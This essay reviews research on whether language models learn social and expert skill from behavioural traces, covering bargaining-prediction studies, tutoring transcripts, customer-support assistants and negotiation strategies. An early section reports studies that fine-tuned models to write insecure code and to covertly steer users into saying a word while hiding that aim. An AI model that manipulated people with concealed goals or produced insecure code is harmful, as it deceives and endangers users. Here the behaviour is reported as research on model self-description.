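Board games offer a simple test of whether a network can recover something its text never states. In 2023, Li and colleagues trained a network, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in lists of Othello moves. They could read the position of the pieces from its internal activity, although the lists never mentioned the board. This supports the claim that a network can build a model of the unstated situation behind a record. But unlike a list of Othello moves, which fully determines the board, a negotiation transcript does not fully determine what a seller would accept.

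In more recent experiments, researchers train a model on examples of choices and then ask it to describe how it chooses. In *Tell me about yourself*, Betley and colleagues (2025) further trained models on examples of risky choices between lotteries. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), these models described themselves as "risk-seeking" when asked about their predisposition. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that a model trained on examples of insecure computer code could state that the code it wrote was insecure.

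Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated both experiments and a third that is closer to social skill. In a game called Make Me Say, one player tries to get the other to say a particular word without saying it first or revealing the aim. The researchers trained a model to play this role and then asked it questions such as which of ten words it wanted the user to say. These are the proportions of answers that matched the trained behaviour, for the larger of the two versions of training they compared:

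| What the model learned to do | Matching answers |
|---|---|
| Take risky gambles | 100% |
| Write insecure code | 82% |
| Get someone to say "ring" | 72% |
| Get someone to say "spring" | 68% |

These results show that a model trained on examples of conduct can describe that conduct accurately, but they don't show where the model learned to connect the two. All the models were post-trained assistants that had already been trained on a great deal of text about risk and manipulation. Bozoukov and colleagues also found that adding one fixed set of numbers to a model's internal activity reproduced nearly all of the effect. So the extra training may mainly have strengthened a disposition that the model could already represent and describe.

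Plunkett and colleagues (2025) ruled out much of this by making the dispositions random. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) describes how they invented 100 people choosing things such as flats, refrigerators or holidays, and gave each person random weights for five attributes. They trained GPT-4o and a smaller version of it on 5,000 choices generated from these weights, without showing the models the weights themselves. The models' later choices closely followed the weights, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.87. When the models were asked how much each attribute mattered, their answers correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights behind their choices. Models without the extra training scored about zero, so common sense about what people like can't explain the result.

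*Can LLMs Introspect?* leaves open whether such a model observes its own decision process or has merely stored a fact about its preferences during training. The answer matters much less for learning from conduct than for introspection, because in either case the model learned the preference weights from choices, without any text describing them. However, those choices came from a formula applied to listed attributes, which is much tidier than what people do in a conversation.

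Later work suggests that making choices and describing the preferences behind them are fairly separate abilities. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) repeated the experiment of Plunkett and colleagues on the Qwen3 family of models. Even small models quickly learned to make the right choices, but only the model with 32 billion parameters could report the random preferences faithfully. At 4 and 8 billion parameters, the reports were worse than chance. Like the students who watched the negotiation video, these smaller models had learned a pattern of conduct that they couldn't state, so a developer who judged them by asking them would have concluded that they had learned nothing.

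*Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) found a similar split by altering models' internal activity. Alterations derived from a model's own risky choices changed its behaviour in all 16 tests but had little effect on how it described itself. Alterations derived from descriptions of risk-takers or of personality did not reliably change behaviour in any of 40 tests. This gives some support to Ryle's view that having a description of a skill is different from having the skill. But the alterations derived from choices kept only about 7% of their effect on a different task. If learning from traces is equally narrow, a model trained on thousands of sales might be little better at handling a dispute between neighbours.

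Asking models about themselves is a poor way to measure what they have learned. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) finds that models' descriptions of themselves are mostly generic, and that training a model to predict its own behaviour also changes that behaviour. To find out whether a model has learned from traces, researchers should test what it does in new situations and treat its explanations as secondary.

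### Separating traces from descriptions

None of these experiments shows what an ordinary language model has learned from the traces in its training text. Manuals and textbooks also teach the same conventions, and explicit instruction and traces can appear in the same text. In a forum thread, for example, someone may ask how to turn down an invitation, receive advice, and then politely decline to follow it.

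Checking for leaked test questions only partly solves this. Kouwenhoven and colleagues searched the training data of two open model families, OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, and confirmed that their false-belief stories weren't in it. The models therefore couldn't have memorised the answers, but they could still have read other stories with the same structure, or a psychology textbook that explains the test.

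A more direct method is ablation, which means removing part of the training text and training again from scratch. A good design would have four models of the same size:

| Model | Records of people interacting | Texts that describe social behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| A | Kept | Kept |
| B | Kept | Removed |
| C | Removed | Kept |
| D | Removed | Removed |

Researchers would replace whatever they removed with neutral text on similar subjects, so that all four models trained on the same amount of text. They would then measure how well each model predicts unseen conversations, including patterns that analysts have recently discovered but not yet published. If B did nearly as well as A, and C did much worse, the skill would have come mainly from traces. If only A did well, a model would need both the rules and the cases, which would fit Ryle's point about the chess player who had memorised every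 maxim.

B might also fail for an irrelevant reason, such as not understanding questions about social behaviour because it has read no discussion of it. The test should therefore compare the probabilities that each model gives to different replies, rather than ask it to explain anything. The test may also need large models, and training four of them is expensive. Each sign of a latent state gives so little information that a small model might learn nothing from traces that a large one would learn a lot from.

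A version that is easier to run would use an invented convention, such as that sellers on an imaginary marketplace never accept less than a price they write without a currency sign. Neither model could have learned this rule from existing text. Researchers could add thousands of made-up chats that follow the rule to one model's training text, and a guide that states it to another's. They could then test whether each model predicts the sellers' behaviour, states the rule and uses it when buying. Plunkett and colleagues did roughly this for private preferences, but without a second model that learned from a description.

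Training-data attribution estimates how much each document in an existing model's training data raised the probability of a particular output, such as a well-judged reply to a low offer. Ranking individual documents would be misleading, because when a convention runs through a million chats, each chat has very little influence, while a single clear manual might have a large effect and top the list. Researchers would have to compare the total influence of the traces with that of the descriptions, then retrain without the more influential group to check the estimate.

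## Predicting people's choices in bargaining and repeated games

Retraining large models without part of their text is expensive. Comparing base models with their post-trained versions is a cheaper test, since many developers release both. If the base model is better at predicting how people bargain, its ability came from next-token training, not from later examples or rewards.

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared 120 such pairs, with between 0.1 billion and 72 billion parameters. They tested the models on 10,050 decisions that people had made in four kinds of game:

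- Bargaining: two players take turns to propose how to divide a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects. Delay can reduce what the money is worth to them.
- Persuasion: over 20 rounds, a seller recommends products that may be good or bad, and a buyer decides whether to buy. The seller profits from every sale, so the buyer has to judge how far to trust the recommendations.
- Negotiation: a buyer and a seller exchange price proposals for one item, which each values differently. Either can accept, reject or walk away to deal with somebody else for no gain.
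- Repeated matrix games: two players choose between two options at the same time, for ten rounds. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player always earns more by defecting, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. In the Battle of the Sexes, the players want to make the same choice but disagree about which.

For each decision, Shapira and colleagues gave each model the rules, the person's role and everything that had happened so far, followed by the start of a line recording the decision. They took the model's forecast from the probabilities it assigned to possible next words, such as "accept" and "reject", in a single forward pass. The models predicted people's decisions but did not play the games themselves. In each comparison, the model whose forecasts had the higher correlation with people's decisions won.

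Base models won 213 of 235 comparisons. For this count, Shapira and colleagues excluded pairs in which either model gave less than 80% of its probability to the permitted answers, and pairs in which both models scored below 0.3. With every pair included, base models still won 380 of 480 comparisons.

The base models' advantage also holds across prompt formats. Post-trained models normally receive text laid out as a chat, but base models won about five times as often as they lost, whether both models received plain text or both received the chat layout. Shapira and colleagues also tried ten versions of the instructions for bargaining and negotiation. In some they told the model to predict what a participant had decided, and in others to be selfish or follow its gut feeling. Base models won 959 of these 1,003 comparisons.

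### Where post-trained models did better

The result reversed for games that people played only once. Shapira and colleagues tested models on 2,416 one-shot matrix games, with about 93,000 decisions, and post-trained models predicted people's choices better in 57 of 71 comparisons. Post-trained models also did better in 62 of 90 comparisons on 1,001 choices between lotteries, which involve no other player.

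A similar pattern appeared within the longer games. In the first round of bargaining, post-trained models won 61 comparisons and base models won 32. From the second round on, base models won 82 to 4. Post-trained models also led in the first round of negotiation (39 to 33) and persuasion (30 to 23), but those leads could easily be due to chance.

Shapira and colleagues conclude that post-training shifts a model's forecasts from how people act towards how they ought to act. In a single simple decision, the two are often close. Over many rounds, however, people bluff, retaliate and bear grudges, and a model trained to give answers that raters approve of will underestimate this behaviour.

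They support this with a standard result about training on rewards. If the base model gives a response $x$ the probability $\pi_0(x)$, and raters score it $r(x)$, the ideal result of training is

$$\pi^*(x)\propto\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

where a smaller $\beta$ lets training move the model further from its starting point. Suppose a base model gives cooperating a probability of 60% and retaliating 40%. If raters score cooperating one point higher and $\beta$ is 0.5, the probability of cooperating rises to 92%. So a mild preference among raters can nearly eliminate a common kind of behaviour. However, raters usually judge an assistant's replies, not its forecasts of other people's moves, and Shapira and colleagues did not trace the change in forecasts to any particular reward.

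Their account also conflates two meanings of "ought". Raters are supposed to favour what is cooperative and fair, but the evidence from the one-shot games concerns the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing only their own. Post-trained models' forecasts had an average correlation of 0.41 with the equilibrium, compared with 0.28 for base models and 0.62 for people's actual choices. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the equilibrium is for both players to defect, which is the uncooperative choice. This evidence suggests that post-training shifts forecasts more towards textbook answers than towards behaviour that raters approve of.

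The one-shot result has another problem. Shapira and colleagues list correlations with human choices for individual models in these games, and all lie between −0.13 and 0.16. Their own rule should have excluded every one of these pairs, yet they count 71 as valid. The listed figures may not account for the fact that they swapped the row labels to stop models from favouring one position, but Shapira and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy. The lottery result is more secure, since the best models of both kinds reached correlations of about 0.8.

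The reversal might also come from what the models had to predict. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested three pairs of models on 59 survey questions about economics. When the models answered many times as individual respondents, base models reproduced the spread of public opinion better. Post-trained models were generally better at stating outright what percentage of people would give each answer. In Shapira and colleagues' data, models had to predict the share of people who chose an option in one-shot games and lotteries, but one person's decision in the longer games. This difference can't be the whole explanation, because post-trained models were better at predicting first-round bargaining decisions, which were also individual. Shapira and colleagues also never asked a model to state a percentage.

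### How accurate the forecasts were

A model can win nearly every comparison and still predict badly. These are the results for the four kinds of game, with the highest correlation that any model of each type achieved:

| Game | Human decisions | Wins, base to post-trained | Best base model | Best post-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 1,788 | 75 to 4 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Persuasion | 3,180 | 32 to 4 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
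| Negotiation | 1,182 | 25 to 1 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Repeated matrix games | 3,900 | 81 to 13 | 0.51 | 0.48 |

If people accepted half of all offers, and a model made yes-or-no forecasts in the same proportion, a correlation of 0.45 would mean that the model was right about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Even a perfect forecaster would score below 1, because people are not consistent. For example, if people accepted half of the offers with a probability of 80% and the other half with a probability of 20%, someone who knew these probabilities exactly would have a correlation of only 0.6. So the best forecasts are moderately good, and nobody knows how much they could improve.

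The best post-trained models were almost as accurate as the best base models, but most post-trained models did much worse, especially in bargaining, which is why base models won so often. The base version of Llama 3 70B scored 0.35 in bargaining. Its post-trained version scored −0.36, which means the post-trained version tended to give higher probabilities of acceptance to offers that people rejected than to offers they accepted.

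Small base models predicted bargaining as well as large ones. Gemma 3 with one billion parameters scored 0.45, while Qwen2.5 with 72 billion scored 0.23. The typical lead of base models over post-trained ones in bargaining grew from 0.22 among models with under three billion parameters to 0.36 among those with at least 14 billion, but because the larger post-trained models were worse. If the forecasts depended on subtle signs of what people are thinking, larger models should have done better, since each sign carries so little information. A one-billion-parameter model may be doing something much simpler, such as giving generous offers a higher probability of acceptance. Shapira and colleagues compared models only with one another, so a rule based on the size of the offer might do just as well.

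The results for repeated matrix games are more encouraging. Larger base models generally did better, and models with about 70 billion parameters scored highest.

### Whether the ability came from traces

Base models could have learned to make these forecasts from behavioural traces, but there are at least three other explanations for their success.

The models may have learned to predict these choices from explicit descriptions. Books on game theory and psychology explain that people reject insulting offers, repay cooperation and punish betrayal, and the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma is one of the most written-about games. The base and post-trained models in a pair have normally had the same next-token training, so comparing them can't show which texts the ability came from. Some of the alternative instructions provide relevant evidence. Telling a post-trained model to predict a participant's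 decision, or to act as a researcher in behavioural economics, should encourage it to use what it has read about behaviour, but base models still won by 105 to 3 and 101 to 5. Post-trained models also did best on the textbook games, so post-training seems to leave textbook knowledge usable.

These results are weak evidence against the idea that base models outperformed post-trained models by relying on descriptions. But every forecast came from a single forward pass, and a post-trained model may need to reason in writing before applying a general principle to a particular case. Removing descriptions from the training text would be a much better test, and would also address the possibility that the text included accounts of these experiments.

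The models may instead have extrapolated from the person's earlier moves, which were in the prompt. Someone who has cooperated six times in a row will probably cooperate again, and a model can continue that pattern without any knowledge of people. The Battle of the Sexes results strongly support this explanation. In the first three rounds, neither model in any pair reached a correlation of 0.3. At least one model reached it in 11 pairs in rounds four to seven, and in 111 pairs in the last three rounds. In one version of the persuasion game, buyers saw only summary statistics instead of the full history, and no pair passed the filters for that version.

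However, simple repetition can't explain the results in bargaining and negotiation. Accepting an offer ends those games, so a player's earlier decisions must all have been refusals, and a model that simply repeated them would predict a refusal every time. It would do better to compare the new offer with what the player had asked for earlier. A person who demanded $60 out of $100 is more likely to accept $55 than $30. Skilled negotiators make this comparison too, but it takes little more than arithmetic.

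The models also had little need to interpret what the players wrote. Bargainers could send messages with their offers in only some games, and base models won 64 to 2 with messages and 76 to 7 without them. In negotiation, they won 27 to 1 with messages and 31 to 1 without them. Their advantage is therefore weak evidence about know-how that lies in wording, such as how to soften a refusal.

Models specialised in computer code were among the best at predicting choices in bargaining and negotiation games. A 20-billion-parameter base code model from IBM's Granite family scored 0.44 on bargaining and 0.41 on negotiation, and a Qwen2.5 code model with only half a billion parameters scored 0.43 and 0.42. Such models are usually trained on ordinary text too, but their success is more consistent with a general ability to continue patterns than with a skill learned from conversation.

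Shapira and colleagues tried removing the dialogue history from the prompt and leaving only the numbers, but too few models gave valid answers for a useful comparison. Another way to test for extrapolation would be to present the same sequence of moves as the settings of two machines. If base models predicted the sequence just as well, their advantage would not depend on knowing anything about people. It would also help to compare their forecasts with those of a simple statistical model fitted to earlier moves.

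Base models may also predict better because post-training damaged a narrow ability in the other models, such as using a long history. General damage doesn't fit the results, because it would make post-trained models worse at everything, and they did better on lotteries. A loss of information alone also wouldn't be expected to produce a correlation of −0.36, since it should move the correlation towards zero.

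*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) provides much larger evidence that post-training makes models worse at predicting people. The study used transcripts of hundreds of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants to measure how much probability each model gave to the participants' actual responses. Base models did better than post-trained models in almost every direct comparison. The average difference was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for models trained to reason. In the Qwen family, the difference grew from 0.02 to 0.16 over four generations, even though the base models kept improving.

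Binz and colleagues considered whether post-trained models were merely overconfident. If so, the models should still have picked the most likely response as often as base models did, but they did not. The study also found that post-training made predictions worse in every type of experiment, which conflicts with the lottery results. Overconfidence could still explain part of this conflict, because the study's measure penalises a model heavily for a confident mistake, whereas a correlation mainly reflects whether the model puts choices in the right order. A post-trained model could therefore do well on the correlation but badly on the study's measure.

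Further training does not have to cause this harm. Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur, a model further trained on human responses from some of the experiments. It predicted responses in new kinds of task better than the model it was built from, by an average of 0.28 standard deviations.

The base models' forecasts correlated with people's decisions in all four kinds of game before any post-training, so their accuracy must have come from next-token training, even if damage from post-training explains the size of their lead. The experiment is therefore good evidence that next-token training teaches models something about how people respond over repeated dealings, and that a model can use it without written reasoning. It is weak evidence that the source was traces, because extrapolation could account for much of the result in the matrix games and persuasion, and a simple rule about offers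 could account for much of it in bargaining.

The results may also not apply to dealings between people, because all the human players faced language models. In the bargaining, persuasion and negotiation games, the researchers did not tell players this and gave the opponent a name such as Alice. In the matrix games, players knew that they might face a person or a machine, and their opponents' moves came from GPT-4. The players were therefore responding to offers and messages that a person might not have made. The Craigslist dialogues are between people, so they would be a fairer test, provided the models had not already trained on them.

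### Forecasts that make people too rational

Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, found a related bias in forecasts models made after reasoning in writing. They used 9,831 choices between gambles, each made by at least 15 people. One such choice might be between a certain $40 and a 50% chance of $100. The gamble's expected value, or average payoff, is $50, but plenty of people would take the $40.

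Liu and colleagues asked five post-trained models from 2024 to predict which gamble a person would choose. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with always choosing the gamble with the higher expected value, while people's actual choices correlated at only 0.48 with that rule. The results were similar when the model estimated the percentage of people choosing each gamble or chose as if it were a participant. When asked to predict monkeys' choices instead, GPT-4o gave answers that were less rational and closer to people's actual choices.

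Written reasoning raised the correlation with human choices in all four models that Liu and colleagues tested with and without it, from 0.60 to 0.64 for GPT-4-Turbo. But it also raised the average squared error in three of the four. With reasoning, the models were better at telling which gambles were more popular but exaggerated how popular they were. Shapira and colleagues scored forecasts by correlation, which may help explain why post-trained models beat base models at predicting lottery choices even though such models overestimate people's rationality. The models in that study did not reason in writing, however, so the cause may be different.

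People make a similar mistake about one another. In a second experiment, models were shown a person's choices between bundles of sweets, or between bundles of electric shocks, and judged how strongly each choice suggested that the person liked a particular item. For the sweets, GPT-4o's ranking correlated at 0.97 with people's ranking, and both were close to the ranking from a formula that assumes the chooser is rational. GPT-4o therefore resembled people much more in interpreting others' choices than in predicting them.

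One would expect this if the models had learned mainly from what people write about behaviour. An author who explains a decision usually gives reasons for it, and Liu and colleagues suggest that editing removes mistakes and bad logic from published text. Unedited writing, such as forum disputes, should contain more of these mistakes. But every model in the study was post-trained, so the bias could equally have come from rewards for correct reasoning. Testing base models in the same way would help separate these causes.

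Newer models may also behave differently. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) tested several families of models on experiments designed to reveal human biases. Larger and more advanced models answered more like people in tasks about preferences, but often gave rational answers in tasks about beliefs. The finding about gambles may therefore be out of date, but models may still overestimate how well people weigh evidence.

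### Adding equations for how people change their minds

If language models assume by default that people are more rational than they are, developers can describe a different kind of thinker to them. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) does this with equations that psychologists and economists use to describe how people change their beliefs. Its persuasion games are built from criminal trials at the Old Bailey in London between 1674 and 1913. A prosecutor reveals the evidence in three stages, and after each stage a language model playing the court estimates how likely the defendant is to be guilty.

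One of the equations, named after the economist David Grether, modifies Bayes' rule. In terms of odds, it is

$$\frac{P(\text{guilty}\mid s)}{P(\text{innocent}\mid s)}=\left(\frac{P(\text{guilty})}{P(\text{innocent})}\right)^{\alpha}\left(\frac{P(s\mid\text{guilty})}{P(s\mid\text{innocent})}\right)^{\beta}$$

where $s$ is the evidence. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 1, this is ordinary Bayesian reasoning. A $\beta$ below 1 describes someone who makes too little of the evidence, and an $\alpha$ below 1 someone who makes too little of what they believed before. For example, suppose the odds of guilt start at 1 to 4 and a witness gives evidence that is eight times as likely if the defendant is guilty. A Bayesian would now put the probability of guilt at 67%. Someone with a $\beta$ of 0.5 would put it at only 41%.

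Large models such as GPT-5 broadly followed these equations when the prompt specified them, but small models did not do so consistently. Cheng and colleagues therefore trained three small models with rewards for matching the equations. On values of $\alpha$, $\beta$ and similar parameters outside the training range, the models' average error in the stated probability of guilt was 26.5% lower than before training. This error is the distance from the equations' answer, so the improvement shows only that the models followed the equations better.

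Cheng and colleagues also compared the models' verdicts with human ones, using 56,623 cases from 446 sessions of the Old Bailey. They found the values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that best fitted each session's verdicts and put them in the prompt. The stronger models then matched the real verdicts roughly 4.7% to 9.1% better than when the prompt described the judge's character. This comparison favored the equations, because their parameters came from the verdicts themselves. Juries decided the verdicts, so the parameters describe a court session rather than a particular judge's mind.

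The fitting step resembles judgemental bootstrapping, in which a researcher recovers someone's policy from their decisions, but Cheng and colleagues then give the result to a language model as an explicit description. This can improve a simulation, but it doesn't show that the model had learned from its training text how people weigh evidence. The method also works only where researchers already have a suitable equation. They have spent decades studying how people revise probabilities, but they have nothing comparable for deciding when to mention another buyer or how to turn down an invitation.

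## Drawing expert skill out of work transcripts

When researchers have no equation for a skill, they can have a language model read records of skilled people at work and write a description of what those people seem to be doing. The researchers can then compare that description with the experts' own account of their skill.

### Transcripts against interviews

*Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* made this comparison in maths tutoring. It used data from Wang and colleagues, who had collected 700 excerpts from conversations between tutors and young schoolchildren. Each excerpt ends with a child's mistake and a novice tutor's reply. Wang and colleagues also asked expert tutors how they would have replied. In one excerpt, a child says that Mike, who had four cookies and ate three, has ten left. The novice calls this a good try and awards a point. The expert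 also praises the attempt, but then suggests drawing four cookies and erasing the three that Mike eats.

Wang and colleagues also interviewed four expert tutors and turned the interviews into a three-step account of how experts respond. The tutor works out what type of error the child has made, chooses a strategy and identifies the intention behind that strategy. Each step has a list of options, and the strategies include asking a question, giving a hint and encouraging the child. The account has no rules for matching options to mistakes, so a novice who learned it by heart would be in much the same position as Ryle's chess player.

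To produce the rival guidance, the researchers gave GPT-4o 320 of the conversations, each with both replies, and asked it to extract the experts' thinking as a series of steps. One version had eight steps, including acknowledging the student's effort, asking probing questions and encouraging another attempt. Another had only three steps, to match the experts' account. GPT-4o also wrote guidance without seeing any transcripts.

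To test each set of guidance, the researchers first had GPT-4o use it to reply to the mistakes in 122 new conversations. Then 456 people who had never tutored maths studied one set of guidance, or none, and replied to five mistakes each. GPT-4o scored all the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and for how caring they were. It also scored its own replies for how human they sounded. The novices' gap is the experts' average score minus the novices' average score.

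| Guidance | Improvement in GPT-4o's replies over no guidance | Novices' gap to experts |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.843 |
| Experts' own account | 0.470 | 0.429 |
| Written by GPT-4o without transcripts | 0.432 | 0.482 |
| Written by GPT-4o from transcripts | 0.716 | −0.088 |
| Written by GPT-4o from transcripts, in three steps | 0.623 | 0.463 |

The guidance from transcripts led to replies that scored 0.246 points higher than those based on the experts' account, and it reduced the gap between novices and experts to about zero. Both advantages over the experts' account were statistically significant. However, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from −0.78 to 0.61, so the novices may still have been somewhat worse than the experts.

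The experts' account was an easy benchmark to beat. It came from only four interviews, and GPT-4o did about as well when it wrote guidance without transcripts, using what it had already learned about tutoring from advice or from records. The fairest way to measure what the transcripts contributed is therefore to compare GPT-4o's guidance with and without them. By that measure, the transcripts improved the model's replies by 0.284 points and reduced the novices' gap by 0.571.

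### What the transcripts added

Much of the improvement was in tone. The novices' replies were significantly more caring with the guidance from transcripts than with the experts' account, by 0.818 points, but not significantly more useful. One reason may be that the guidance from transcripts included an instruction to begin by acknowledging the student's effort, which is easy to do. About 60% of replies written with it opened with something like "Great job" or "Good try", compared with about 40% for the guidance written without transcripts. In the experts' account, encouragement was only one of many options.

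Advice on tone is also easy to find in print. The researchers gave GPT-4o general tips from two university teaching centres on correcting students, and its replies scored about as well overall as those based on the guidance from transcripts. The replies based on the tips were at least as caring but less useful, by 0.404 and 0.603 points. When GPT-4o drew its guidance from all 420 available conversations instead of 320, the resulting replies scored higher overall than those based on either set of tips.

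So the experts' account was nearly as useful as the guidance drawn from transcripts, and the general tips were just as caring. Someone who combined the two might have matched that guidance without reading any transcripts. This is worth testing because it would show whether the transcripts contain anything that good written advice does not.

The scoring is also open to doubt, because GPT-4o judged replies that it had written or helped to shape. The researchers checked its scores against those of eight experienced human tutors on 40 replies. The rank correlation was 0.71 overall, 0.79 for caring and only 0.54 for usefulness. The main results held when xAI's Grok did the scoring, and when two Claude models from 2025 carried out the whole procedure. But with Claude 3 Haiku, an older and weaker model, the experts' account did better than the guidance from transcripts.

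A more serious doubt is whether the scores measure expert skill. The expert tutors' own replies scored only about 0.04 points higher than GPT-4o's replies without guidance, so either the experts were hardly better than an unguided model from 2024 or the scale misses part of what they know. No child read any of the new replies, so the study can't show which would have helped a child learn. The experts were also responding to an excerpt rather than talking to a child, so their replies lack whatever skill goes into adjusting to a child's reaction.

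Despite these problems, the tutoring study is fairly good evidence that a reader can extract something useful from records of skilled replies. GPT-4o could also state what it had extracted, unlike the students who improved most by watching an example negotiation. But it read the transcripts in a prompt, not during training, so the result bears mainly on whether the skill is present in the text, and much less on whether a model would have learned it from next-token training.

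### Whether workers pick up better habits

In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) followed 5,172 customer support agents through months of work answering technical questions by chat for a large American software company. Most of the agents were in the Philippines, and their customers were small businesses in the United States. The company gave some agents an AI assistant, mainly in the autumn and winter of 2020–21, that read their chats and suggested replies, which they could use, edit or ignore.

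The firm that supplied the assistant further trained a version of GPT on customer chats labelled with their outcomes, such as whether the agent solved the problem and how long the chat took. The firm also flagged chats by agents whom the software company considered top performers. Further training favoured replies that showed empathy, gave the right technical documents and avoided unprofessional language. The model could therefore learn which replies tended to go with good outcomes, and it learned that phrases such as "Happy to help you get this fixed asap" did.

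Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour. The least skilled fifth improved by 36%. The most skilled fifth did not improve, and the quality of their chats fell slightly. Agents with the assistant performed as well after two months in the job as other agents after more than six. Managers decided who got the assistant first, which could have distorted the comparison, but a small randomised pilot gave similar results.

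Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the assistant passed the best agents' habits on to the others. As evidence, they measured how similar the agents' messages were in meaning, on a scale where 1 means identical. The similarity between high-skill and low-skill agents was 0.55 without the assistant and 0.61 with it, and the low-skill agents' writing changed more. The increase is fairly large, since even one agent's messages from different months had a similarity of only about 0.67.

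However, this could have happened without the agents learning anything. They followed 38% of the suggestions on average, and two agents who paste in the same suggestion will sound alike. Occasional software failures provided a better test of learning, because agents then had to write every reply themselves.

During these outages, agents who had used the assistant for about a month were not much faster than before they got it, but those who had used it for three months were faster. The improvement appeared among agents who had followed its suggestions closely from the start, not among those who had mostly ignored them, as one would expect if people learn by trying a suggestion and seeing how the customer reacts.

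The outage evidence is weaker than the main result. Outages were rare and didn't happen at random. The estimates are noisy and imply that agents saved more time during outages than when the assistant was working, probably because the chats were of different kinds. The researchers also had no record of which individual chats ended in a solution, so they could measure only how long chats lasted. It is reasonable to conclude that some agents learned something lasting, but not that they learned the better agents' way of dealing with people.

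Some of it was probably technical knowledge. The assistant also linked to the company's documentation, and it shortened chats by 14% on fairly uncommon problems, where it saved the most time, and by about 10% on the most common ones. An agent who has never set up a wage deduction for child support needs instructions more than tact. But customers also wrote more politely to agents who had the assistant, and asked for a supervisor less often. This could be explained by better handling of customers or by quicker answers.

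The larger gains among weaker agents are not strong evidence of transferred expertise either. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite experiments in which less skilled people also gained most from general tools, including ChatGPT. Those tools had no special training on the work of the participants' best colleagues. A model that writes competently will help a poor writer more than a good one, regardless of how it learned to write.

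A newer experiment also found a decline among top performers, so the earlier result looks less like chance. In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly gave some of Alibaba's customer service agents an assistant that drafted a diagnosis and a solution at the start of each chat. On average, agents with the assistant worked faster and got higher ratings, but customers came back with the same problem just as often. The weakest agents gained most, while among the top fifth, ratings fell and more customers came back.

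The top agents used the assistant less than the others and were more sceptical of it, so Ni and colleagues do not think they relied on it too heavily. These agents handle several chats at once, and the best seem to have let their attention drift from a chat once the assistant had drafted the opening. Expert skill may therefore include routines, such as dividing attention between customers, that don't appear in the transcript of any one chat. A tool that imitates good replies can disrupt those routines.

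In the experiment, agents with the assistant also replied faster and sent a larger share of the messages later in the chat, when the assistant was no longer helping. They may have learned during the chat, but a good opening might also have made the rest easier.

### Learning from what worked

At both support companies, agents decided how to use the suggestions, so it is hard to separate what the software had learned from what the people contributed. In *METRO*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a language model hold the conversations itself. They drew strategies from the set of Craigslist dialogues that includes the television sale and from 1,017 conversations in which one person tried to persuade another to donate to Save the Children.

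The method has two parts. In the first, a model judges whether each message from the buyer or persuader helped, based on the other person's response, and then writes a short rule. For example, when a seller signals that the price is firm, a buyer should offer something like immediate collection rather than just repeat a lower price.

In the second part, the method groups together similar points in different conversations and records what people did next and how each conversation ended. It favours sequences of moves that often led to a deal or a donation. A sequence that succeeded three times out of three might just have been lucky, so the method uses the lower end of a confidence interval instead of the raw success rate:

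$$p_{\text{low}}=\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}-z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $\hat p$ is the success rate, $n$ is the number of times people used the sequence, and $z$ is 1.96. A sequence that succeeded three times out of three gets 0.44, while one that succeeded 80 times out of 100 gets 0.71 and ranks higher. The full ranking also accounts for how good the outcomes were and adds a small bonus for sequences that people used often.

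During a new conversation, the system finds the most similar group and retrieves several short rules and one longer sequence. The language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, adapts these to the situation before it replies. When it played the buyer against 200 simulated sellers, it reached a deal in 57.5% of conversations, compared with 18.5% with only basic instructions. In the charity task, it secured donations in 78% of conversations, compared with 62%.

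The strategies produced more deals, but at worse prices for the buyer. Yang and colleagues measured price on a scale where 0 is the seller's target and 1 is the buyer's. With failed negotiations counted as 0, the average was 0.189 with the strategies and 0.154 without them. Dividing by the share of conversations that ended in a deal gives about 0.33 per deal with the strategies and 0.83 without. Part of this difference arises because the model with basic instructions made deals mainly with easy sellers, but its average was also higher among the sellers designed to be agreeable, at 0.37 compared with 0.31. With the strategies, the model seems to have learned to close deals more than to bargain hard, which fits a method that ranks sequences mainly by whether they ended in a deal.

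Tests with real people were small. Five volunteers from the researchers' own group and their academic colleagues each had twelve conversations with every system. As a buyer, the system with the strategies made a deal in 48.3% of conversations, compared with 28.3% for the model with basic instructions. The next-best system, which learned its strategies from simulated conversations, reached 46.7%, or about one fewer deal in 60 conversations.

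Yang and colleagues call their sources expert transcripts, but admit that the speakers were probably ordinary people and not professional negotiators or fundraisers. The results are therefore better evidence about sorting ordinary conduct by how well it worked than about expert skill. In another test, they built strategies from three sets of 500 bargaining dialogues:

| Source of the strategies | Conversations ending in a deal |
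|---|---|
| Human dialogues selected as good | 44.0% |
| Human dialogues selected as poor | 31.5% |
| Dialogues written by GPT-5 | 50.0% |

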